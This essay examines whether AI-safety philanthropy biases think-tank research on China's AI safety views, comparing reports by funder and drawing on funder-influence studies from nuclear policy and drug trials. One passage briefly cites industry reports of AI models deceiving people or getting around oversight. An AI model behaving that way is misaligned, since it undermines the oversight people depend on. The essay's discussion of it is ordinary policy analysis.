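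Build American AI has paid for messages about China more directly than any foundation is known to have done. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals, such as $5,000 for a TikTok video, to present China's technological rise as a threat. An employee of one agency told her that the aim was to shift public debate subtly. Lorenz knew about the campaign because the agency had tried to recruit her.

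The group also supplied sample scripts. In one, a parent who has just learned about China's efforts worries that it will get the family's personal data and take American jobs, and ends with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!" The script appears in *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), published by People's Daily Online. In it, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper used Lorenz's story to argue that America exaggerates the Chinese threat. People's Daily said that influencers had been paid about $5,000 a video, whereas Wired had described offers rather than payments. People's Daily also said that some influencers had not disclosed who was behind the posts.

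Safety groups recruit influencers as well. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that these groups had approached science educators and people who already post about AI, including the hosts of the YouTube channel Veritasium. Some of the groups want an immediate halt to work on superintelligent AI. Both camps also use organisations that can conceal their donors. *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, published by Transformer, reports that Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards, had passed at least $5.5 million to political committees without naming the original donors. Anthropic has given Public First $20 million. Build American AI and Innovation Council Action, which promotes the Trump administration's AI policy, can also keep their donors secret.

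The Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, according to Pixel Envy. Donald Trump gave that institute $1 million, and his former chief of staff oversees it. Pixel Envy presents Bull Moose as an ally of OpenAI's side in the contest over AI rules, but cites no payment to the group from Leading the Future. The Bitcoin Policy Institute campaigns for American leadership in computing infrastructure. Sam Lyman, who wrote its report, had been public policy director at Riot Platforms, a digital assets and AI infrastructure company, and chief speechwriter to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary who announced the official AI dialogue with China in September. These connections are good reasons to check Lyman's work, which gives the wrong interval before the Sanders panel, but they do not make his grant figures false.

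In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to measure the campaign against safety groups. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets from September, identified dozens of accounts that promoted the criticism, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. One portrayed effective altruism as a "doomer cult", and another connected AI safety with the "woke left". All nine became much more common after September 8, when Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, announced his resignation in a widely read thread about AI.

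Johnston concluded that an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives had generated and amplified much of the criticism. He named Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Andreessen Horowitz, among others. He also found that people with no known industry ties had posted heavily, as had a few on the left who think the fears are industry hype.

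Johnston's method can show who posted often, but not why. He looked for accounts that were making these attacks, so his collection cannot show how important they were in the whole debate. Coordination isn't needed to explain a sudden increase after a resignation that drew 173 million views. Wang's article has the same weakness. Both men looked at the reaction to the same few months of news, found people on the other side who knew one another or shared donors, and inferred a campaign. Johnston was more careful, reporting evidence against his thesis and accepting that well-funded safety groups also deserve scepticism.

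An earlier investigation by Johnston (2026), *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, bears more directly on China. It found suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to block sales of advanced AI chips to China. The similarities hinted at coordination but did not establish who, if anyone, had paid for the posts. Commercial money need not favor hawkish policies. A chip company that wants to sell to China and an AI developer that fears Chinese competition can both dislike safety regulation but want opposite export policies.

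### Has anyone shown that a funder changed a conclusion about China?

None of these accusations documents a funder changing a researcher's conclusion about China. Jacobin's claim about the origins of the chip controls is the closest in subject, but the magazine identified no analyst whose views had changed. Build American AI's script is the clearest case of a payer supplying the message, but the group approached influencers, some of whom may already have believed the message.

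The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that engagement research is independent, because the accusers mostly investigated other things. An investigation of data-centre protests would not reveal whether a Carnegie analyst had softened a paragraph about Chinese regulators. The critics had strong motives to find such a story, and a congressional committee had the power to demand documents, but it demanded Singham's. An accuser making the case against safety-oriented philanthropy would need to start with a particular report on China, obtain its drafts and the correspondence with its funder, and ask the authors what they had believed before the grant.

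## A comparison of reports by funder and conclusion

If safety-oriented philanthropy makes research friendlier to China, the reports it funds should be more optimistic about cooperation than reports with other funders. None of the accusers compared the two groups. Most of the reports are free to read and the largest grants are public, so a rough comparison is possible.

### Twelve texts and a rule for sorting them

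The comparison covers twelve texts from 2021 to 2026. A text counts as hopeful if accepting its main conclusion would make a reader in Washington more willing to work with China on AI safety, and as hawkish if it would make the same reader more willing to limit China's AI capability. A text counts as sceptical if it mainly casts doubt on whether the people in China who worry about catastrophe have much power. A text counts as mixed if it supports both cooperation and limits, or describes Chinese policy without favouring a course of action.

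The table lists each report under the largest recorded funder of the organisation or project that produced it, because grant notices name organisations and projects, not individual reports. Some of these attributions may be wrong, since a think tank with several donors can pay for a report with money from any of them.

Four of the texts are hopeful. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, found "mounting evidence" that Chinese scientists and officials shared Western fears of an AI catastrophe. He called binding agreements "a long shot", but thought the two countries were closer to recognising a common threat than they had been a year earlier. Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* (2024), from IAPS, identified government-linked Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the British and American safety institutes. The list is mainly useful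 to people who want to contact those institutions. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, examined the China AI Safety and Development Association, the official counterpart that China launched in 2025. Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* series describes a growing Chinese debate about catastrophic risk, though it has also reported that industry associations' safety projects dealt mostly with content and data security.

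The mixed texts vary more. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) concluded that the risks and benefits of cooperation depend on the area of research. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) described how Chinese policy swings between control and growth as leaders' view of the country's technology and economy changes. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 follow-up by Singer, Elmgren and Guest, welcomed new Chinese work on testing models but found little substantive action. In 2026, RAND published a strategy for the transition to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). According to *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), the strategy advises the United States to secure a geopolitical advantage and also to build technology for verifying possible agreements. The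 headline of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) continues "Don't count them out either."

The two hawkish texts concern chips. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a CSET paper from January 2021, identified where in chip production the United States and its allies had the most leverage. A companion brief recommended ways to keep and use that leverage, including export controls on chipmaking equipment. Open Philanthropy later gave applicants the paper as an example of research on national competitiveness that it might fund. IAPS published the other text, *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*. Its publications list places this text directly after a notice of *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*.

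The sceptical text comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank that Eric Schmidt founded and has largely funded. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) argues that China's main debate is about control and speed. On this account, the Communist Party worries that AI will weaken its control over information and social order, but also wants businesses and the public to adopt AI quickly. The people who worry about losing control of AI appear to have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

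| Text | Date | Organisation | Main funder | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, on the chip supply chain | January 2021 | CSET | Open Philanthropy | Hawkish |
| Concordia AI's series | 2023 onwards | Concordia AI | Undisclosed | Hopeful |
| Sheehan | August 2024 | Carnegie | Open Philanthropy | Hopeful |
| Elmgren and Guest | October 2024 | IAPS | Open Philanthropy | Hopeful |
| Bucknall and colleagues | April 2025 | Oxford, RAND, Carnegie and others | Unclear | Mixed |
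| Singer and colleagues | June 2025 | Carnegie and IAPS | Open Philanthropy | Hopeful |
| IAPS, on whistleblowers | 2025 | IAPS | Open Philanthropy | Hawkish |
| Singer and Sheehan | July 2025 | Carnegie | Open Philanthropy | Mixed |
| AI Frontiers | October 2025 | Authors of the June 2025 paper | Open Philanthropy | Mixed |
| RAND, in Clark's summary | 2026 | RAND | Unclear | Mixed |
| Atlantic Council | September 2026 | Atlantic Council | Many donors | Mixed |
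| SCSP | September 2026 | SCSP | Eric Schmidt | Sceptical |

Of the seven texts funded by Open Philanthropy, three are hopeful, two mixed and two hawkish. Of the other five, one is hopeful, three are mixed and one is sceptical. The hopeful share is 43% among the texts Open Philanthropy funded and 20% among the others, a difference in the direction the critics would predict.

Chance could easily produce that gap. Randomly assigning the four "hopeful" labels among the twelve texts would put at least three in the Open Philanthropy group 42% of the time (210 of 495 possible assignments). Changing one label would also close most of the gap. A stricter reader could call Sheehan's 2024 paper mixed because of its comments on binding agreements, which would lower the Open Philanthropy group's hopeful share to 29%.

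The choice of texts matters even more than the labels. CSET has published many papers on chips, and adding ten of them would make Open Philanthropy look like a hawkish funder, while adding every newsletter about Chinese AI safety would have the opposite effect. A hand-picked sample like this one can show that a kind of report exists, but not how common it is.

The twelve texts in the table also overlap. Sheehan, Singer, Elmgren and Guest, in various combinations, worked on six of them, and the October 2025 article draws on the same research as the June paper. Knowing who paid for a text can also influence how a person labels it. A better comparison would start from a complete list of publications and have several people label the texts separately, with the authors' and funders' names removed.

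### One funder, opposed conclusions

The hawkish reports in the table count against the claim that Open Philanthropy tells its grantees to be friendly to Beijing. Open Philanthropy was the main funder of both CSET, whose influence on the chip controls Jacobin complained about, and IAPS, which used some of its budget to publish advice on catching people who break American export rules.

These conclusions can conflict in practice. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. The academy belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association and has hosted discussions between Chinese and Western scientists about catastrophic risk. According to an article in AI Frontiers, the listing does not ban non-commercial contact but is "sure to have a chilling effect" on it. Guest, a researcher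 at IAPS, co-wrote that article, so he was describing export rules as an obstacle to engagement while his employer was publishing a plan to enforce such rules better.

Still, the labels make the disagreement look larger than it is. The Carnegie commentary on the official talks favoured both chip controls and dialogue, and a funder with the same view could have paid for every Open Philanthropy report in the table without supporting anything it disagreed with.

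Like the grants to hawkish think tanks, the mixture of conclusions does not rule out a selection effect. The table has no text by an Open Philanthropy grantee with the main message that China's safety community is powerless, although the October 2025 article comes close. But the table contains only one sceptical text, and if it were placed at random, it would fall outside the Open Philanthropy group 42% of the time.

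That text is also closer to the safety funders than it might look. Schmidt, like Tallinn and Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, and he also funds AI safety research. Readers who want scepticism about China from people unconnected to these donors would have to look elsewhere, perhaps among the conservative institutions that Good Ventures was reluctant to fund.

Companies have also funded the rivalry side of the debate. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes an article in The Atlantic sponsored by the consultancy Booz Allen and written with the think tank CSIS. The article presented the contest with China as at least as consequential as the space race. Booz Allen sells technology services to the American military, so it stood to gain from that view. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center, itself takes money from Open Philanthropy.

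### What the funded reports have in common

A table that sorts texts by their conclusions would not show a premise they share. Most of these texts assume that very advanced AI is coming and could cause a catastrophe, or at least that the possibility deserves much attention. RAND's strategy, in Clark's summary, aims both to secure an American advantage and to ensure "humanity's survival with agency". A hawk and an optimist who share that premise will disagree about chips but agree about what is at stake, and someone who thinks the danger is mostly imaginary would object to both of them.

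The funded authors differ in how carefully they treat the premise. Sheehan wrote that scientists were divided over whether AI could threaten humanity, that some policy experts saw the topic as a distraction from present harms, and that he would not try to settle the matter. Singer and colleagues wrote that the evidence for catastrophic risks was "still inconclusive" but was accumulating, and cited reports from Anthropic and OpenAI about models that deceived people or got around oversight. Their claim was reasonable in 2025, and it also fitted the funder's outlook.

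Some of the evidence about China comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which are run by an organisation that Open Philanthropy and Tallinn have both funded. Sheehan cited two statements from the dialogues as signs of Chinese concern, and Singer and colleagues used the same meetings to show that Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and the policy scholar Xue Lan take catastrophic risk seriously. A donor can therefore pay for a meeting and later for a report that cites the meeting's statement as evidence that cooperation is possible.

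The statements are still evidence, because Yao and Xue chose to sign them. Yao has also said similar things without a Western host. In 2024 he told a conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "we are going to be eliminated" if they did nothing. But a larger number of statements adds little evidence, since foundations can pay for more meetings with the same people.

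Sheehan relied mainly on the decision of the Third Plenum in July 2024, rather than on the dialogues. In that decision, the Communist Party's leaders called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so the phrase could have referred to censorship. Sheehan pointed out that it came in a passage on disasters, food and drug safety, and biological threats, while a separate section dealt with AI-generated content. He inferred that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though he could not say which ones. Anyone who reads Chinese can check his argument against the text, regardless of who funded the work.

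That paper is harder to place in the table because it was published in the gap between Open Philanthropy's two awards for Sheehan's project. Researchers would be most tempted to censor themselves at such a time, when they do not know whether their funder will renew its support.

### The June 2025 Carnegie paper

The paper on the China AI Safety and Development Association brings together two of the main grantees and deals directly with whether China takes catastrophe seriously. It draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. The paper identifies the association's main purpose as representing China in international discussions. The association is a coalition of universities, laboratories and research groups under ministries, and it gives a platform to well-connected people such as Yao, Xue and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying.

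Singer and colleagues called the creation of China's AI safety institute "a significant victory" for Chinese experts who had long warned about AI catastrophe. They traced its history from a few worried scientists in the late 2010s to the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain and the United States announced their own safety institutes. Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference the following June were enthusiastic about a similar body. Several Chinese groups then seemed to compete for the role, and websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute appeared. The winning coalition debuted in Paris in February 2025.

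The paper concludes from this history that ideas about AI safety can spread between rival political systems without a treaty. Few conclusions would please a funder of international dialogues more, because this one suggests that contact with foreign scientists changed Chinese institutions. The order of events is consistent with that claim, but it would be the same if Beijing had seen other countries setting up institutes and wanted to be included in international discussions.

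The report favors this second explanation, saying that Beijing's backing "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". Both explanations can be true, since officials may have wanted diplomatic standing while the scientists wanted safety. But they lead to different expectations. A government that feared an accident in one of its own laboratories would want somebody to test Chinese models, whereas a government that wanted to join international meetings would need little more than a name and some respected representatives.

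The paper's evidence fits the diplomatic explanation better. The association seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and it was not set up to test models. The British institute, by contrast, started with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. The association published its website only in English. Its English name puts safety before development and its Chinese name reverses the order, which the paper suggests might be an effort to suit each audience.

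The paper also includes facts that someone promoting engagement might have preferred to omit, since an American official could cite several of them as reasons to avoid the association. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has a branch that works with the military industry. The quality of some Chinese safety tests was unclear. People who worried about catastrophe were a minority in a policy debate mostly about growth and competitiveness.

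Another account of the same body supports the factual parts of the Carnegie paper. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, from Stanford University's DigiChina project, described the association as a consortium of existing institutions with Tsinghua University as its main contact. It found no clear sign that the association was a formal government office, and noted that many links on the English-only website did not work. The Carnegie paper's hopefulness therefore lies in its interpretation, especially its suggestion that the association's leaders may be influencing Xi Jinping. The evidence was a recent speech by Xi that echoed some of their concerns. Xi could have got those ideas from many other people, though the paper did say only that the leaders "may" be influencing him.

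The paper is least independent in its choice of question. It advises foreigners "seeking to engage China on AI safety", and suggests that they focus less on formal agreements and more on helping shared technical concerns become established in Chinese policy. It mentions American fears that cooperation could improve technology with military uses, but does not assess whether the fears are justified. The choice to give advice on engagement rather than assess those fears is a matter of agenda setting.

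Guest and Elmgren's earlier work points to selection more than pressure. Guest co-wrote IAPS's 2023 guide to running dialogues with China, and the two wrote about possible Chinese counterparts in 2024, so they plainly thought engagement was worth studying before they started this paper. Carnegie and IAPS had also each received a new two-year grant from Good Ventures in April 2025, two months before publication, so neither needed to please the funder to stay funded through the coming year. The acknowledgments list six people who gave comments, including Sheehan, and no funder.

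### Hopeful claims and later events

None of this shows whether the reports were right, but some of them made claims definite enough to compare with what happened next. In the June 2025 paper, Singer and colleagues wrote that the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July would show how much influence the association had at home. The signs to watch were how seriously China's top leaders discussed the risks of the most advanced AI and whether concrete commitments followed.

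The results were disappointing. At the conference, Chinese companies renewed safety commitments that 17 firms had first made in December 2024, with slightly more attention to catastrophic risk. DeepSeek, an original signatory, did not join the second round. None of the Chinese companies that had signed a separate set of international commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was also uneven. Premier Li Qiang backed a new World AI Cooperation Organization, part of a diplomatic effort that increasingly focused on spreading the use of AI.

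The most encouraging development was a framework for managing the risks of advanced models. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published it together, along with test results for Chinese and foreign systems, so here too Concordia contributed to the progress it reports on.

These findings come from the October 2025 article in AI Frontiers, written by the three people who had set the test. They concluded that the association had "so far taken little substantive action" on global risks. If they had wanted to protect a hopeful thesis or a funder's feelings, they could have let the date pass without comment. The article is among the better evidence against self-censorship in this small group of researchers, but it is not evidence about analysts whom the funder never chose.

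The June paper was too pessimistic about relations between the two governments, whereas a slant towards cooperation should have made it too optimistic. It said that prospects for American and Chinese engagement on catastrophic AI risks "remain limited" and that there was minimal American interest in dealing with the association. Fifteen months later, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) noted that the talks had begun even while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

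However, the agreement had little substance. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which commit them to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for incidents. Only the American version refers to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. SCSP pointed out that neither side agreed to slow anything down, and that Trump said he still intended to outpace China. Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) likewise thought the two countries faced a shared risk but would keep competing.

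Sheehan's 2024 forecasts have held up better. He expected competition to make binding agreements unlikely but thought narrow technical work was possible. By November 2026, the governments were planning to share methods for testing models but had not agreed to any binding limits. He also suggested watching for a Chinese equivalent of the British and American safety institutes, which he thought would be a strong signal of official concern. China created one six months later, but without the testing role that would have made it a strong signal.

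His larger claim was that worry about catastrophe was spreading from scientists to Chinese leaders. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, supports this. According to SCSP, the framework recognises loss of control and biological dangers from AI as risks, and this account carries more weight because SCSP's text is sceptical. But a government can list a risk in a framework without requiring any company to test for it, and the standards body behind this one answers to the internet regulator, which mainly deals with online content.

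The strongest evidence for Sheehan's view came that November in an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. The essay warned that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could produce systems whose goals conflict with human expectations and that threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post also warns that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change in policy, and notes that the essay does not call for slowing AI development.

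Sheehan is well qualified to judge the essay, but the essay supports a thesis he had published two years earlier. Someone with no stake in that prediction might have been less impressed. Few people in the West can read such a text closely and compare it with earlier Party writing, and several of those who can are in the table above. Four days after the essay appeared, Trump said, following his meeting with Xi, that the two leaders would do "some joint guardrails". China's record of the meeting was short and added little detail.

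Much of the reporting from the autumn of 2026 supports the opposite conclusion. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) wrote that Beijing had dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. Just before the September summit, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) described each country as seeing the other as the problem. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reported that many Chinese people found predictions of doom remote and distinctly Western. The article suggested that if an AI went rogue, Beijing might simply shut it down, cut off the internet and round up those responsible.

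Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out six kinds of AI risk in a September 2026 essay, which showed that the security services worried more about people misusing AI than about the machines themselves. He began with hostile forces using fake video and automated accounts to turn people against one another, and warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could cause unrest. His remedies included stronger Party leadership, tighter control of online information and better domestic technology. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) also argued that Beijing feared people using AI to tear society apart more than it feared the machines.

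Sheehan wrote in 2024 that falling behind the United States worried China's leaders at least as much as safety did. These reports don't refute that, but they do make it harder to treat a few alarming sentences in official documents as the government's settled view. China's leaders may hold several views at once, with the security ministry worrying about unrest and some scientists and Party theorists worrying about extinction. An analyst who reads mostly one group's writing will get a partial picture.

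The sceptics have made mistakes too. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, recalls that several experts had long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled". The phrase means convinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, is coming and will matter enormously. By November 2026 Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling self-improving AI "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese companies now expected AGI but not yet superintelligence. SCSP claimed that the people worried about loss of control have little authority. It is too early to judge that claim, though less than two months later the Qiushi essay gave their fears an official outlet.

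Careful wording makes most of these claims hard to score. When Singer and colleagues wrote that "potential regulatory action may be forthcoming", no later event could have proved them wrong. Forecasts stated as probabilities can be scored with a standard measure, the Brier score, which is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Sheehan's "long shot" cannot be scored this way because it does not give a probability. If he meant a 5% chance of a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and none is reached, he would score 0.0025. If he meant 25%, he would score 0.0625. Over enough forecasts, such scores could show whether analysts with safety funding expect too much of China.

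## Studies of funder influence in nuclear policy and medicine

Sorting twelve texts by funder cannot show whether a grant changed anyone's conclusions, because the analysts who received grants may already have held the same views. A controlled study would compare similar analysts who worked on the same question with different funders. Nobody appears to have published one on research about Chinese AI policy. Other fields have better evidence, and medicine has the most precise measurements. The field most like engagement research is probably nuclear weapons policy, where a small group of specialists, many in think tanks, advises governments on how to avoid a catastrophe.

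### Interviews with nuclear weapons analysts

In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) examined 45 of the world's leading foreign policy and defence think tanks to find out whether the field's reluctance to consider radical disarmament was related to its donors. They counted donations from companies that make or maintain nuclear weapon systems and from 39 governments whose security strategies rely on nuclear deterrence.

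They reported that all 45 think tanks took such money, with 58% taking it from companies, 91% from governments and 56% from both. Allowing for the overlap, those percentages come to about 93%, or 42 of the 45, so the "effectively all" in their abstract is safer. Their definition of a donor with an interest in nuclear weapons is also broad. It includes every NATO member, so a grant from Norway's foreign ministry counts.

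The interviews are better evidence of influence. In 2020 and 2021 Egeland and Pelopidas spoke to nine current or former think tank analysts and four grant managers, who had worked for two governments, a defence contractor and a foundation. They picked some interviewees at random and found others through referrals, without trying to get a representative sample. They said their evidence made donor influence plausible but did not prove it.

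All but one or two of the nine analysts admitted to censoring themselves, and all nine thought self-censorship was a problem in their field. They avoided topics more often than they changed conclusions. One analyst, asked whether they had ever avoided a topic because donors or managers would dislike it, answered "all the time". Another, who studied disarmament in a nuclear-armed country, avoided the most controversial subjects. A third could discuss the role of capitalism in security only within strict limits, because the think tank hoped to attract corporate donors.

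Direct censorship was rarer. One senior researcher resigned after a director cancelled their project and blamed pressure from its main funder. Another interviewee's think tank went bankrupt when a government suddenly withdrew its funding, which the interviewee attributed to the think tank's critical work on deterrence. The interviewees were anonymous and the funders gave no account of these incidents, so there may have been other reasons for the cancellation and the withdrawal.

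The grant managers had less reason to exaggerate, since their statements reflected badly on their employers. The contractor's manager was not very interested in the research and hoped that recipients would hesitate to contradict the company. A former manager at a foreign ministry described the power to refuse future grants as the ministry's "main deterrent". Open Philanthropy's staff have said nothing like this in public.

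Egeland and Pelopidas concluded that donors had most influence through "perspective filtering", which combines selection and agenda setting. Much of a think tank's budget comes from contracts for specified work, so its staff spend their time on questions that interest donors. One analyst said that nobody would fund work questioning nuclear deterrence. On a panel recorded in the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025), Pelopidas said that people often defend think tanks by pointing out that analysts believe what they write, but he thought this missed the point because funding can lead a think tank to hire people who already agree with the funder.

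Some interviewees were more positive. One, with more than 15 years of leadership experience, said they had kept their intellectual integrity and had probably lost some donors as a result. Another felt safer because their main funder could not easily withdraw its money. Interviewees disagreed about Open Philanthropy's favoured remedy, a wider range of donors. One thought having several donors gave analysts more freedom, while another said donors with conflicting interests had forced analysts to weaken their arguments until everyone could accept them.

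Egeland and Pelopidas did not interview similar analysts without such funding or compare what the same people wrote before and after a grant. Analysts also censor themselves to protect friendships, security clearances and future government jobs, so the interviews cannot show how much of the caution would remain if the money came from elsewhere.

A larger obstacle to applying the study to engagement research is that it left funding from donors who want to abolish nuclear weapons to future research. Egeland and Pelopidas assumed that money from nuclear interests would encourage cautious advice whether or not a think tank also took money from abolitionists, whose donations they believed were comparatively tiny. Coefficient Giving is more like the abolitionist donors, or the Carnegie Corporation, a grantmaking foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment, than like a missile manufacturer.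 According to notes of a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2014), the corporation funded nuclear policy research, track two diplomacy on Iran and North Korea, and the training of new experts. Safety-oriented philanthropy funds much the same mix of work on AI.

The one foundation manager in the study worked for a progressive foundation and complained that supporters of arms control were "out-gunned and out-funded". In AI safety philanthropy, by contrast, the largest donor is a foundation committed to a cause. The study suggests questions to ask that foundation's grantees, but nobody has interviewed them in the same way, so how they would answer is unknown.

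The MacArthur Foundation, one of only two large foundations funding nuclear policy work, announced in 2021 that it would stop, citing a lack of impact. Egeland and Pelopidas expected weapons companies and governments to gain influence as a result. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding China work, that work's other donors would probably gain influence too.

### How think tanks have replied

Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) reported these findings without quoting a reply from any think tank. The magazine belongs to the Quincy Institute, which campaigns for a less militarized American foreign policy and so has a stake in the argument.

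Some think tanks had answered a similar accusation two years earlier. *How the nuclear weapons industry is dominating think tank research* (2021), in the same magazine, described a study of 12 think tanks that received $10 million in one year from 21 companies with nuclear weapons contracts. Think tanks contacted before publication cited their reports on arms control and policies on intellectual independence. The researchers replied that staff might not notice a funder's influence, but conceded that they had not proved any influence.

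Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, gave a fuller defence in an interview with a colleague, published as Bateman and Cuéllar (2026), *Inside the Hidden World of Think Tanks*. He said that Carnegie's endowment gave it unusual freedom, that it reviewed its scholars' work rigorously, and that it turned down donors who wanted a report to prove a particular point. He accepted that some scholars bend their work to attract money.

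Refusing such donors protects Carnegie against direct instruction, but does less to prevent donors from choosing to fund institutions that already agree with them. Cuéllar also said that Carnegie openly starts from the premise that some international cooperation is good for the United States and the world. A donor who shares that premise does not need to ask for a favorable conclusion. But Carnegie held the premise long before Open Philanthropy existed, so it cannot have come from that donor.

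Another speaker on the Quincy panel, Estefanía Terán Valdez of the consultancy On Think Tanks, thought that how a donor gives money mattered more than who the donor was. She presented a survey of 297 think tanks in 95 countries, in which 20% got at least 80% of their income from a single donor. IAPS, with 95% of its recorded money from one funder, would fall in that minority. She said that short-term project grants, even from several donors, leave a think tank less time to develop its own ideas than core funding does. If she is right, Matt Sheehan's two-year project grants may restrict him more than IAPS's general support restricts its staff. But her evidence was self-reported, and a think tank that depends on one donor may be reluctant to call that a problem.

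Having more donors may also add less independent judgement than it seems to. Michael Hartmann, who worked for almost 20 years at the conservative Bradley Foundation, told the panel how its staff used applicants' lists of their other funders. If another foundation was already supporting the applicant, that gave them "comfort" in recommending a grant. Sometimes staff saw the list as a warning. Donors who support Coefficient Giving's grantees may likewise rely on its judgement.

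### What drug trials show

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known summary of research comparing medical studies by who paid for them. Written for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, it combined 75 papers, each of which compared drug or device studies sponsored by companies with studies that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

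Lundh and colleagues reported that company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to have results showing that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to have favourable overall conclusions (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). They rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

If 50 of every 100 studies without company money favoured the product, then at these ratios about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would have favourable results and about 67 would have favourable conclusions. That difference is large enough to mislead doctors, but most of the favourable conclusions in sponsored studies would probably have been favourable without company money.

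The sponsored studies were no less rigorous by the usual standards, and they were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their results less often, with a risk ratio of 0.83. If conclusions matched results in 90 of every 100 independent studies, they would match in about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones.

A newer Cochrane review also found a larger difference in conclusions than in results. It examined systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question. Those whose authors had financial conflicts of interest were about twice as likely to favour the treatment in their conclusions (a ratio of 1.98, based on seven studies). The review found no evidence that their results differed, though only two studies had compared results.

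*Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?* matched 25 analyses of combined trials that were industry-sponsored with 25 that were not. All of the sponsored analyses reached favourable conclusions, compared with 80% of the rest, but the measured treatment effects did not differ importantly where they could be compared.

*Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found almost no difference in measured effects between heart and circulation trials with and without industry money. But industry had funded 88% of the trials, so there were few others for comparison. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* compared 409 trials that all had some industry money. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding.

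This is relevant to engagement research, which is largely interpretation. In the June 2025 Carnegie paper, for example, the optimism came more from the interpretation than from the facts. One paper cannot establish a pattern, but the medical evidence suggests that readers should check especially carefully whether the facts support the advice.

A small comparison could easily miss an effect as large as the one in the drug example. If safety funding raised the share of hopeful reports by the same amount, from 50% to 67%, a researcher would need about 130 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. The earlier comparison covered only twelve texts, and there may not be enough separate English-language studies of Chinese AI safety to fill both groups.

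### The same drugs with different sponsors

Even 8,000 trials cannot by themselves show that sponsorship causes favourable findings, because companies may pay for trials of drugs that work well. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by examining antidepressants and antipsychotics that researchers had tested against the same rival drugs with different funding.

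For example, Wyeth sold the antidepressant Effexor, and its rival Eli Lilly sold Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across the whole dataset, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial than when the same drug was tested against the same competitors without that sponsorship.

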